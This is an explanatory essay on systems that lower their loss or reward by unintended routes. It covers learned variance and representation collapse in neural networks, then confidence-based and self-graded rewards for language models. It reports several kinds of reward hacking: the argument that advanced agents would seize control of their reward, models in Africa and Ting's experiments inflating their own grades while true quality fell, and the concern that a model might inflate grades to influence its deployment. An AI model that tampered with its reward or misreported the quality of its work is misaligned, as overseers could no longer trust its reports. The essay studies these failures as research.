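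Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue the opposite about advanced agents that learn their goal from observations. When people send such an agent a large reward, they mean that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may instead conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. It then has a reason to take control of the reward. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. They also raise concerns about several proposed remedies, including risk aversion.

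An agent won't necessarily favor a hypothesis just because it can't be refuted. Its prior might make the intended goal much more probable, though an agent with enough at stake may still want to test the alternative, as with the keyboard. Turner's objection also applies at an earlier stage, because a network that simply repeats what worked in training may never form hypotheses about what its reward means. The two arguments are largely about different systems, and Cohen and colleagues' argument applies better as systems get better at modeling their own training and planning around it.

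*Two notions of a goal: target states vs. success metrics*, a later discussion on LessWrong, distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure used to train it. If training stops before deployment, the deployed agent acts only toward the states it has already learned to pursue. People keep learning while they act. Turner's distinction is easier to apply to a system whose training has ended, because new rewards can no longer change what it pursues.

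Africa and Ting restated the case for tampering in 2026. They assume that an agent can always tamper to get the maximum reward of 1, and that honest actions yield at most a smaller amount, r. Tampering then yields at least 1 − r more reward at every step, so it is the best policy however much the agent discounts the future. Turner could accept this proof and still deny that training will find that policy.

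Their experiments test his position more directly because they used REINFORCE, one of the methods his note covers. Language models learned to inflate their own grades when those grades set their reward. A model can learn this without any concept of reward, because if it gives a high grade by chance, training makes high grades more likely. Taking over a keyboard in Oxford would require a long series of steps that earn no reward until the last one, so a system is unlikely to discover it by chance and would probably have to plan it.

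## Neural networks that lower their loss by claiming noise or discarding detail

Training adjusts a neural network to reduce a score called the loss. Sometimes the loss also depends on something other than the predictions that the network is learning, such as how noisy the data are or how to summarize them. Training can then reduce the loss by changing the noise estimate or the summary instead of improving the predictions. A system that took over a keyboard to set its own reward would have to act, and probably plan, but a neural network can lower its loss in this way without doing either.

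### A network that estimates its own noise

Suppose a network looks at a photograph and estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows. It should be confident about a richly textured scene and unsure about a blank wall. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, had a network predict a variance along with each distance and trained both outputs on

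loss = ½ (squared error / variance + ln variance)

which is the surprisal of the correct answer without its constant. Nobody has to tell the network how noisy each pixel is, because, as with the thermometer, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. Pixels with a high predicted variance then have less influence on training, which protects the network from wrong labels. Kendall and Gal called this learned loss attenuation and reported that it improved performance by 1 to 3%.

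As in the cold room, the ln variance term makes it costly to treat everything as noise, but the network can still ignore the parts it finds hard. If a prediction is off by 4 and the variance is 1, the loss is 8. Raising the variance to 16 cuts the loss to 1.89. Correcting the prediction would be better still, since that would bring the loss to 0 even with the variance left at 1. But training proceeds in small steps, and the size of each step depends on the gradient, which is how steeply the loss changes as an output changes. Ignoring its sign, the gradient on the prediction is

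error / variance

An error of 4 therefore gives a gradient of 4 when the variance is 1, but only 0.25 when the variance is 16. Raising the variance weakens the correction to the prediction, and as long as the prediction stays wrong, the high variance remains the best fit.

### Ten million updates and still wrong

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained networks on a sine wave with hardly any noise. A network trained on squared error alone found the best fit in about 100,000 updates. A network that also learned the variance still missed part of the wave after 10 million updates.

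It begins by drawing roughly the best straight line through the wave and raising the variance to cover the gaps. This state is stable, because the errors above and below the line balance and nothing pushes the line to bend. Eventually chance variation in the training data lets one stretch of the wave start to fit. The variance there shrinks, the gradient there grows, and that stretch improves further while the rest falls behind. The table shows the gradients when each variance has settled at the squared error. (The last two columns are explained below.)

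| Error | Variance | Gradient with learned variance | Gradient with β = 0.5 | Gradient with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

The point that the network predicts well gets forty times as much correction as the one it predicts badly. Seitzer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training on squared error while rarely showing the network the points it predicts badly. In the worst part of the wave, the effective chance of drawing a given point fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

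The stuck network resembles the agent that would not move its expectation from 22 degrees and had to treat its errors as noise. The network's variance correctly matches the size of its prediction errors, but it is wrong to attribute those errors to the data. Unlike the agent, which refused to learn, the network could still reach the true curve, which has the lowest loss. The correction is too weak to get it there in any reasonable time.

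The neglected points are sometimes important. In a simulated task, the network had to predict how an object would move after an agent's action. It predicted the easy cases very precisely and gave a fraction of the others a high variance. Seitzer and colleagues found that these high-variance cases were the most important in the dataset, the ones that captured non-trivial physical interactions.

### Giving the hard cases their weight back

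Seitzer and colleagues' correction multiplies each point's loss by its variance raised to a power β, and treats the multiplier as a fixed number so that training can't lower the loss by changing it. The gradient on the prediction becomes error / variance^(1 − β). With β at 0 this is the original loss, and with β at 1 the predictions learn as they would from squared error. They generally got the best compromise at 0.5. The typical error fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064 in the object task, and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 in a harder task with a robot arm.

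Learning a variance still reduced accuracy on some datasets. Plain squared error was the most accurate method, or statistically tied with the most accurate, on all 12 standard datasets. The same was true of the corrected loss with β at 0.5 on 7 datasets and the original loss on 5.

No value of β is right for every task, because a point with high variance may be noisy or just difficult, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

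Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, studied a setting where hard cases are often rare ones. A network that estimates people's ages from photographs is trained on few 80-year-olds. In their illustration, it might be uncertain by 10 years about a clear photograph of one, compared with 2 years for someone of a common age. Their method increases the correction when predicted uncertainty is high, especially for rare ages, whereas the usual weighting reduces it. It did best on two of three measures of accuracy for the rarest cases in three datasets. But a photograph labelled with the wrong age also produces a large error, so the method risks fitting the network more closely to the wrong label. Kendall and Gal's attenuation was useful because it reduced the influence of such errors.

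Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) generally did not see it in their experiments. When they trained networks until the predictions stopped improving, then rescaled the variances using data held back from training, many existing methods worked well. For one molecular energy, the original loss gave an average error of 5.89, not much worse than the 5.64 from a network with a single constant variance. They studied networks large enough to fit every training example, and Seitzer and colleagues had noticed that larger networks tended to do better on the sine wave. So the failure may mostly affect networks that are small for their task or stop training early, although nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement.

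Large networks have the reverse problem. They can memorize their training data, including the noise, so their errors shrink toward zero and so do the variances they estimate. Such a network is far too confident about anything new. Jordahn and colleagues address this by training the predictions first and then fitting the variance on held-back data, so that the network's precision depends on errors it could not remove by memorizing.

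### The easiest thing to predict

A network can also lower its loss by changing what it predicts. Predicting every pixel of the next video frame takes a lot of work, much of it on texture and lighting. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead turns each frame into a list of numbers called an embedding and predicts the next embedding. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that the embedding is supposed to leave out whatever can't be predicted. This is sensible for details like the flicker of leaves, but the network could also make prediction easy by giving every frame the same embedding, which would discard everything that distinguishes one frame from another.

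A network could summarize a thermometer reading by multiplying it by a number w, and predict that the next summary will equal the current one. If the temperature then changes by 4 degrees, the squared error is (4w)², which is 16 when w is 1 and 0.16 when w is 0.1. When w is 0, the error is always zero, but the summary contains no information about the temperature. Researchers call this representation collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, in which all inputs get nearly the same embedding, from dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings vary in only a few of the available dimensions.

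The clearest demonstration is in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020). Their system, SimSiam, makes two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping it in different ways, and encodes both with the same network. A second, small network, the predictor, predicts one copy's embedding from the other's. The lowest possible loss is −1. To test whether the embeddings were useful, Chen and He froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

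Chen and He ran the system with and without a "stop-gradient", which treats the target embedding as a constant when computing each update. Training can then move the prediction toward the target but can't move the target toward the prediction. With the stop-gradient, the classifier was right 67.7% of the time. Without it, the loss quickly fell to −1, lower than with the stop-gradient, but the classifier scored 0.1%, the same as guessing. A network whose training diverged would also do no better than guessing, so Chen and He checked how much the embeddings varied between photographs. Without the stop-gradient, every photograph had the same embedding.

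### Keeping the embeddings apart

It isn't obvious why the stop-gradient works. A constant embedding would still achieve the best possible loss, and the stop-gradient only makes training unlikely to arrive there. The stop-gradient isn't sufficient alone, because the score went back to 0.1% when Chen and He kept it but removed the predictor. They suggested that training alternates between improving the encoder for fixed targets and updating the targets. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) instead proposes that the predictor and stop-gradient together counteract the embeddings' drift toward a common center.

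Other remedies change the loss so that a constant embedding no longer scores well. VICReg penalizes embeddings that vary too little across a batch of inputs, which would stop w from shrinking to zero in the thermometer example. It also penalizes correlations between dimensions, since a network could otherwise meet the variance requirement by copying one varying number into every position. Older kinds of training already guard against constant embeddings, because reconstructing the input requires an informative embedding, and reproducing human labels requires one that at least keeps the categories apart.

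Balestriero and LeCun compare the search for safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole and propose a single penalty, SIGReg, that pushes the embeddings toward a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. For each batch, SIGReg picks random directions, measures how far each embedding lies along them, and compares the results with a standard bell curve. If every input gets the same embedding, the values along each direction are identical and don't form a bell curve. A classifier trained on the resulting embeddings was right 79% of the time on the same 1,000 categories, though with a much larger network than SimSiam's.

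Balestriero and LeCun claim that SIGReg eliminates collapse. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that collapsed embeddings can easily pass its test. They confined batches of 64-dimensional embeddings to 32 dimensions and adjusted them to minimize the penalty, and the test accepted 90% of the batches as properly spread out. With 256 dimensions, it accepted a batch in which three quarters of the dimensions had collapsed. Larger batches helped, but checking more directions did not. Their replacement test, which compares the lengths of embeddings and the angles between them, rejected all the collapsed 64-dimensional batches that SIGReg had accepted.

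Das and Chaudhari also noticed a connection between collapse and learned variance. Some photographs are ambiguous, so their altered copies get embeddings that point in different directions. If all copies of a photograph have embeddings of equal length, its contribution to the loss is proportional to length² × disagreement. Suppose an ambiguous photograph has a disagreement of 3, a clear one has a disagreement of 1, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. Giving the ambiguous photograph the longer embedding gives a total of 4 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 13, while giving it the shorter one gives 1 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. Training therefore shortens the embeddings of ambiguous images, much as a learned variance discounts hard points. Das and Chaudhari consider this a benefit and use the length as a confidence score to identify images unlike those in the training data.

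### World models in 2026

Collapse matters most for world models, which predict the results of actions so that a robot or program can plan. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) reviews how current designs avoid it.

| Safeguard | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, with a stop-gradient | V-JEPA 2 | Poorly understood in theory |
| An encoder trained beforehand and then frozen | DINO-WM | Limited to what that encoder already captures |
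| Variance and covariance penalties | PLDM | Seven loss terms to balance, unstable training |
| Predicting pixels | DreamerV4 | Effort spent on irrelevant detail |
| SIGReg | LeWorldModel | Weaker in very simple environments |

LeWorldModel has only two loss terms, the prediction error and SIGReg. It beat PLDM by 18% at pushing a block into position but did worse than both PLDM and DINO-WM in the simplest test, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that the two-room setting has too little variety to fill the distribution that SIGReg requires. *UniJEPA* (2026) extends the same kind of regularizer to a single model of images and video.

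A collapse would leave an agent that plans like LeWorldModel unable to tell which plans reach its goal. LeWorldModel encodes the current scene and a picture of the goal, predicts the embedding that each sequence of actions would lead to, and picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal's embedding. If every scene had the same embedding, that distance would be zero for every plan, including doing nothing. Active inference agents keep preferences out of perception to avoid believing that their goals are already met. A collapsed world model would have the equivalent of that belief even without preferences, because it couldn't represent the difference between success and failure.

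It is harder to notice when a network discards only some details. Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply when objects teleported, but the rise when an object changed color was not statistically significant. Ignoring color is probably harmless when the task is pushing blocks, but it could make a model fail at sorting them by color, and the prediction error alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

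Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVL-JEPA*, argue that a world model can pass every general check for collapse and still lose the information that planning needs. These checks measure how varied the embeddings are overall, so a model could pass them by encoding the scenery in detail while predicting almost the same change for two actions with different physical effects. To prevent this, they also train the model so that a small extra network can infer the action from the change in the embedding. In a second stage, they train the model to ignore visual noise. Clean and noisy images are easiest to match if the embedding drops information, so they freeze the extra network and still require that it can infer the action.

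With noise added to the camera images, success at pushing a block rose from 15.3% to 81.5%. Part of that gain must come from practice with noisy images, but success also rose from 14.0% to 62.0% with shifted color saturation, which the model had not practiced on. Without any disturbance, success on a task with a robot arm and a cube rose only from 73.2% to 78.2%.

### No wish and no plan

These networks treated data as noisy or discarded detail without having a self-image to protect or a plan to improve their scores. This only required an objective that let training adjust the measure of error along with the predictions. The variance sets how much an error counts, and the embedding sets what can count as an error at all. So if a person discounts whatever he can't predict, that alone is poor evidence that he has a motive.

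The father who decided that his son's worst subject didn't matter did something like collapsing an embedding. Once "good student" no longer depends on mathematics, a bad grade in mathematics produces no error. But he dropped only the distinction that hurt, whereas a collapsed network loses good grades along with bad ones. A learned variance discounts points that are hard to predict, whether or not the news is welcome. So neither failure can explain why the father's mistakes favor his son.

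The network also shows none of the unease that made the father look up the price of a tutor. A complete collapse removes the information that might contradict the embedding, leaving no second hypothesis to conflict with it. The failure is also far easier to detect and treat. Chen and He could measure the variation in the embeddings directly and test them against labeled photographs. They prevented the collapse by changing how the computer calculated one gradient.

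Learned variance is closer to the theory that delusions begin with misjudged precision, which also doesn't involve a wish. But the errors are opposite, because the customer at the bakery gave too much weight to details he couldn't predict, while the network stuck on the sine wave gives such details too little.

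## Language models rewarded for their own confidence or their own grades

A network that inflates its noise estimate still predicts something outside itself, such as the distance to a wall. In 2025, several research groups instead trained language models on rewards that depended only on what the models produced. Most groups rewarded a model for being confident or for agreeing with itself, but one experiment had models grade their own work and used the grade as the reward. Confidence rewards often improved performance on mathematics problems for a while and then stopped helping, whereas self-grading mostly taught models to give themselves high grades.

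### Voting on the right answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to probabilities it computes, so it can give different answers to the same question. Developers who train models to solve math problems usually compare each answer with the correct one and reward matches, so somebody has to supply the correct answers.

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a model's most common answer as the label in place of the correct answer. The model answers each question 64 times. Responses that match the most common answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Training makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the updated model then generates new answers to choose the next label.

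Suppose a model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. In a simplified version of the training, each update doubles the odds of the winning answer.

| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 20% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The model's accuracy has risen from 50% to almost 100% if A is correct, but fallen from 30% to about 1.8% if B is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that, in general, this reward drives the most likely answer toward a probability of 1 whether or not it is correct. The vote can also, by chance, pick an answer that isn't the model's most likely one. B would beat A about 3% of the time with 64 responses, and would win a majority 22% of the time with three.

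These updates follow the same exponential formula as wishful belief, but here the "utility" is assigned to whichever answer is already ahead, so training would have favored B if B had started in the lead.

### How accuracy can rise without new information

Accuracy improves even though the vote contains no information about the correct answer beyond what the model already had. Suppose the model faces many questions like this one and its probabilities are accurate, so that A is right for 50% of them, B for 30% and C for 20%. A model that draws its answers at random in these proportions is right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. A model that always answers A is right 50% of the time, a gain of 12 percentage points.

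The updates also make the model's confidence less accurate. After two updates, the model is right 45% of the time, but it gives A a probability of 80% when A is right for only half of the questions. The average surprisal of the correct answer has risen from 1.03 to 1.25. Since the model does answer better than before, the updates count partly as learning and partly as distortion.

Training on the majority vote improves a model only if the vote is right more often than a single response, a condition that Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) set out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* If the most common answer is usually wrong, training on it makes the model worse from the first update.

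### The gains reported in 2025

Zuo and colleagues tested voting on models including several from Alibaba's Qwen family. The largest gains came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a set of 500 easier problems. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On the AIME, Llama-3.1-8B, a general model from Meta, improved from 4.6% to 10.0%, while a model from the French company Mistral dropped from 0.8% to zero.

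The models trained on the same questions they were later tested on, but without seeing the correct answers. Sharpening their answers to each question separately could not have made them more accurate than their original votes. But on another set of competition problems, a smaller Qwen model's average response became more than 20 points more accurate than its original vote. Training on one set of problems also improved results on others. The models had evidently changed how they solved problems in general.

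One such change may be that their responses were no longer needlessly long. On the easiest of the 500 problems, the smaller model's average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, and its accuracy rose from 26% to 71%. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so any that reached the limit before stating an answer couldn't be correct.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded "self-certainty" instead of using voting. Self-certainty is how far the model's next-token probabilities are from equal, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged over the response. If the three answers in the example were tokens, self-certainty would rise from 0.07 to 0.52 after two updates.

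With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on the 500 problems, compared with 63.6% for a copy trained on correct answers. Its accuracy on a programming test also rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, whereas training on correct mathematics answers lowered it to 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding the whole response, not just the final answer, encourages the model to spell out its reasoning. A smaller model's rise from 0.2% to 71.1% on grade-school problems is less impressive than it looks, because that model initially answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

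Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a reward that rises as the model's entropy falls, where entropy is the average surprisal of the model's output under its own probabilities. In the example, it falls from 1.03 to 0.64. A model that lowers its entropy gets better at predicting what it is about to write, much as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent could perfectly predict a signal it had programmed. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of rewarding lower entropy in the later stages of training language models. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from minimizing entropy across several model families, but acknowledges that some of the largest came from models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions.

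### After the first twenty steps

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared self-certainty with two entropy rewards. Most of the models not yet trained to follow instructions improved for about 20 training steps and then declined. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 500 problems for some of these runs. "Instruct" marks a model already trained to follow instructions.

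| Model | Reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Token entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Token entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 49.6 |

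The mathematics model, however, kept improving, and so did Qwen3-4B with the entropy reward, although that Qwen3-4B run fell from 50% to 31% on the harder 2025 AIME. These results conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that training was stable with self-certainty but collapsed with an entropy reward. For Qwen3-4B, entropy clearly worked better than self-certainty. The safer confidence measure seems to depend on the model and the training settings.

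Zhang and colleagues also examined where the early gain came from. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer on 291 problems, but 31 of these answers were in the wrong format and didn't count. At step 20, it reached the right answer on 289 problems and formatted all but one correctly. The score had gone up by 28 problems because the model presented its answers properly, while its ability to find them was unchanged. By step 40, it found only 261. (The paper gives this last figure as 235, but its own breakdown shows that 235 is the number of wrong answers.)

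Training also reduced the use of words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps", which often introduce a check or a change of direction. One problem asks for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, and then kept questioning it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps with the entropy reward, it found the answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it added up the x terms incorrectly and gave −5x + 3 without checking it. The reward had first removed needless doubts, then also removed doubts that might have caught a mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from underconfidence to overconfidence.

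### One answer for every question

Longer training can cause a worse failure than overconfidence, in which the model gives the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a voting reward on about 17,400 competition problems. Its accuracy on three other tests had roughly doubled after 400 to 600 steps, but then collapsed while its reward jumped. By step 1,200, it responded to every question with incoherent text followed by the answer "1".

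If a model gives the same answer to every question, its answers always agree, so it earns the maximum reward. This is equivalent to the networks giving every video frame the same embedding. Developers try to prevent such changes by penalizing the model for moving away from its original probabilities. This penalty has the same form as the one for departing from an honest belief in Caplin and Leahy's account of wishful thinking. Shafayat and colleagues gave their penalty a weight of 0.001, which corresponds to a β of 1,000, compared with 0.5 for the wishful participant in the shock example.

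The model did not collapse when it trained on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME. Training compares each response's reward with the average for that question, so once all the responses agree, none is reinforced over the others. The model's responses soon agreed on the 30 questions. With thousands of problems, the model kept encountering new disagreements, which it could eliminate all at once by giving the same answer to every question.

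Three changes prevented or delayed the collapse. One was to hold back 1% of the problems, with their correct answers, and stop training when accuracy on these peaked. Another was to have the original model vote once on every problem and keep those labels throughout. Answering "1" to everything then earns little, because most of the labels are something else. The third was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which can be identified from the size of the original majorities without any correct answers. Training on these problems did not collapse in three passes through the data, but the reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left little to learn from.

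Zhao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about fixed standards. When they used the original model to score confidence throughout training, their model learned by about step 100 to add an already solved problem to its answer. The scorer gave the extra text a high confidence score, so the reward rose while accuracy dropped. This didn't happen when the current model did the scoring. The two findings are compatible because a model can match a fixed label only by giving that answer, whereas it can raise a fixed scorer's confidence with any text the scorer can easily predict. It therefore matters most whether the model can raise its reward without working on the problem.

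### What predicts success

Zuo and colleagues divided the 500 problems into five levels of difficulty and found that voting raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 points on the hardest. They attribute the difference to how much the model already knows.

Results also varied with the model's starting entropy. Zhang and colleagues blended a base model with its instruction-trained version in various proportions, then trained the blends on self-certainty. Blends with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved considerably, while those at 0.44 or less barely changed. A model with low entropy has little uncertainty left to remove. But blending also changes everything else that instruction training had changed, including how well the model formats its answers, so the experiment doesn't show that entropy caused the difference.

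Papers from 2026 focus on how much to trust the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the most common answer may reflect a systematic mistake, and that reducing dozens of responses to one winner discards information about the rest. According to *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak. Its method rewards an answer only when agreement meets a strict standard, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers.

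High reward accuracy doesn't show that training is moving a model toward the right answer to a question. This challenges an argument that Zuo and colleagues made for voting on hard problems. On the AIME, their model's votes were initially right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, which they call a "lucky hit". Suppose two of ten responses say 12, one gives the correct answer of 20, and the other seven give seven different wrong answers. The vote picks 12, so the rewards are wrong for the two responses that say 12 and the one that says 20. The other seven correctly get zero, which makes the rewards 70% accurate. But training reinforces only 12, and the correct answer becomes less likely along with the rest. The improvement on the AIME more plausibly came from questions on which the vote was right.

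A model can have both high entropy, which leaves room for improvement, and strong agreement among its answers, which makes the vote trustworthy. The entropy Zhang and colleagues measured is uncertainty about each token, and a model can be unsure how to phrase its reasoning while still usually reaching the same answer. Such a model would be the best candidate for these rewards, though none of these experiments tested that combination directly.

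*Two is better than one* (2026) reports that rewards based on a single signal collapse under extended training, while a combination of signals remained stable on five mathematics tests and two programming tests. Even a reward that combines agreement with certainty could fail, because a model that answered "1" to everything with total confidence would score perfectly on both. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that researchers still lack a formal framework for determining when a model's own labels are reliable. For now, a developer can expect better results from a model that already solves many of the problems and gives consistent answers to most of them, but would still need some correct answers to know when to stop training.

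### Models that set their own grades

A confidence reward initially has some connection to being right. Africa and Ting removed that connection by making the reward whatever grade the model gave itself. In their formal version, the model's action has two parts, a response and a grade between 0 and 1. The designers care about the quality of the response, but the reward is the grade. Their proof shows that the best policy there is to tamper with the reward by awarding a grade of 1. A nonsensical summary graded 1 earns more than a good one honestly graded 0.8.

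Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were trained on three tasks: deciding whether film reviews were positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score |
| Honest | Yes | The true score |
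| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade models received the same instructions for grading themselves, so any difference between their grades should come from the link between grades and reward.

The difference was clearest in summarization. Llama's reward in the Selfgrade arrangement climbed to about 0.95, but its true score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control arrangement. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average true score, was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews in the Selfgrade arrangement. They also report substantial inflation in arithmetic but give no figure. Mistral still got 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades.

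The Honest models also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, although their grades did not affect their reward. In arithmetic and film reviews, their inflation was close to zero or negative. If their summaries' true scores were close to the Control models', their average grade was around 0.75. Linking the grade to the reward would then have raised the average grade to about 0.97, and most of the remaining increase in inflation would have come from worse summaries.

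The summaries probably got worse because each training update applied to the response and the grade together, so a poor summary followed by a grade of 1 received as much reinforcement as a good one. Once the model always gives itself a 1, every reward equals the average and learning stops, as it does when all the votes agree.

### Does ambiguity make inflation worse?

Africa and Ting conclude that inflation is worst in ambiguous tasks. They suggest that when a model is unlikely to earn a high score honestly, the guaranteed reward for a high grade becomes more attractive early in training. This resembles the shock experiments, in which people were more biased about patterns that were harder to tell apart.

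The inflation measure makes the comparison difficult, though, because no grade can exceed 1, so inflation can't be larger than 1 minus the true score. A model that is right about 80% of film reviews and always gives itself full marks has an inflation of 0.20, which is the reported figure. A model with a true score of 0.05 can reach 0.95. The two models could therefore have the same tendency to overgrade themselves, or to grade without regard to the quality of their work, and still produce these figures.

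Africa and Ting used ROUGE as the true score for summaries. It measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so a model that gives itself 0.75 may be judging the summary's quality fairly even if the ROUGE score is lower. That could explain much of the inflation in the Honest arrangement, but it can't explain the gap between the Honest and Selfgrade models, because the same scoring applied to both.

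Testing the models on a task with clear answers that they usually get wrong, such as multiplying long numbers, would separate the effect of ambiguity from that of difficulty. If inflation were just as high on that task, ambiguity would not be the explanation. This separation was easier in the shock experiments, where the experimenters could make a pattern harder to see without changing the task or the scoring.

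The experiment is weak evidence of how often models would inflate their grades elsewhere, since Selfgrade gave them direct control of the reward. Both models were also small, and Africa and Ting think larger ones might resist inflating their grades or do it more subtly. They also warn that a model aware of its situation could inflate its grades even when they don't set its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it. They saw no sign of this in their models, but they did not design the experiment to look for it.

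### Is it motivated reasoning?

A model that always gives itself a 1 doesn't necessarily believe its work is good. Training made it more likely to write that grade. A useful first check would be to have the trained models grade summaries they didn't write, which Africa and Ting didn't do. If a model gave everything full marks, it would only have learned to write "1". If it favored its own summaries over equally good ones by another model, it would look more like the father who excuses his son's grades but not the neighbor's child's.

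Howe and Carroll (2025) apply the term "motivated reasoning" to language models whose written reasoning comes to justify the behavior that training rewarded. This is closer to self-deception than grade inflation is, because the model produces arguments and not just a number. The term is more than a loose comparison if the reward explains which conclusion the arguments support. Researchers could check this by training two copies of a model to favor opposite conclusions and giving both the same evidence. If each copy argued for the conclusion it was rewarded for, their training, not the evidence, would explain the difference. The confidence rewards would fail this test, since they strengthen whichever answer the model already considers most likely, whether or not that answer is desirable.

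Even so, past rewards may bias a model without giving it a wish. The father would presumably stop making excuses if he stopped caring how his son did at school, but a model may keep defending its conclusions after training ends, when they no longer earn it any reward. That could be a habit. The written reasoning may also be a poor guide to how the model reached its conclusion, because training shapes that text too. So it can't show that the model holds a belief in the human sense, let alone that it has hidden a truer one from itself.

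One way to test whether a model has a habit or something more like a motive would be to remove its excuse, as a pay rise did for Pliushch's reluctant student of Italian. If the model had only learned a stock phrase, it would repeat the phrase after new evidence had made it irrelevant, or give up the conclusion. If it instead kept producing new arguments for the same conclusion, each adapted to the evidence that had defeated the last, its behaviour would be harder to describe without saying what it was trying to protect.
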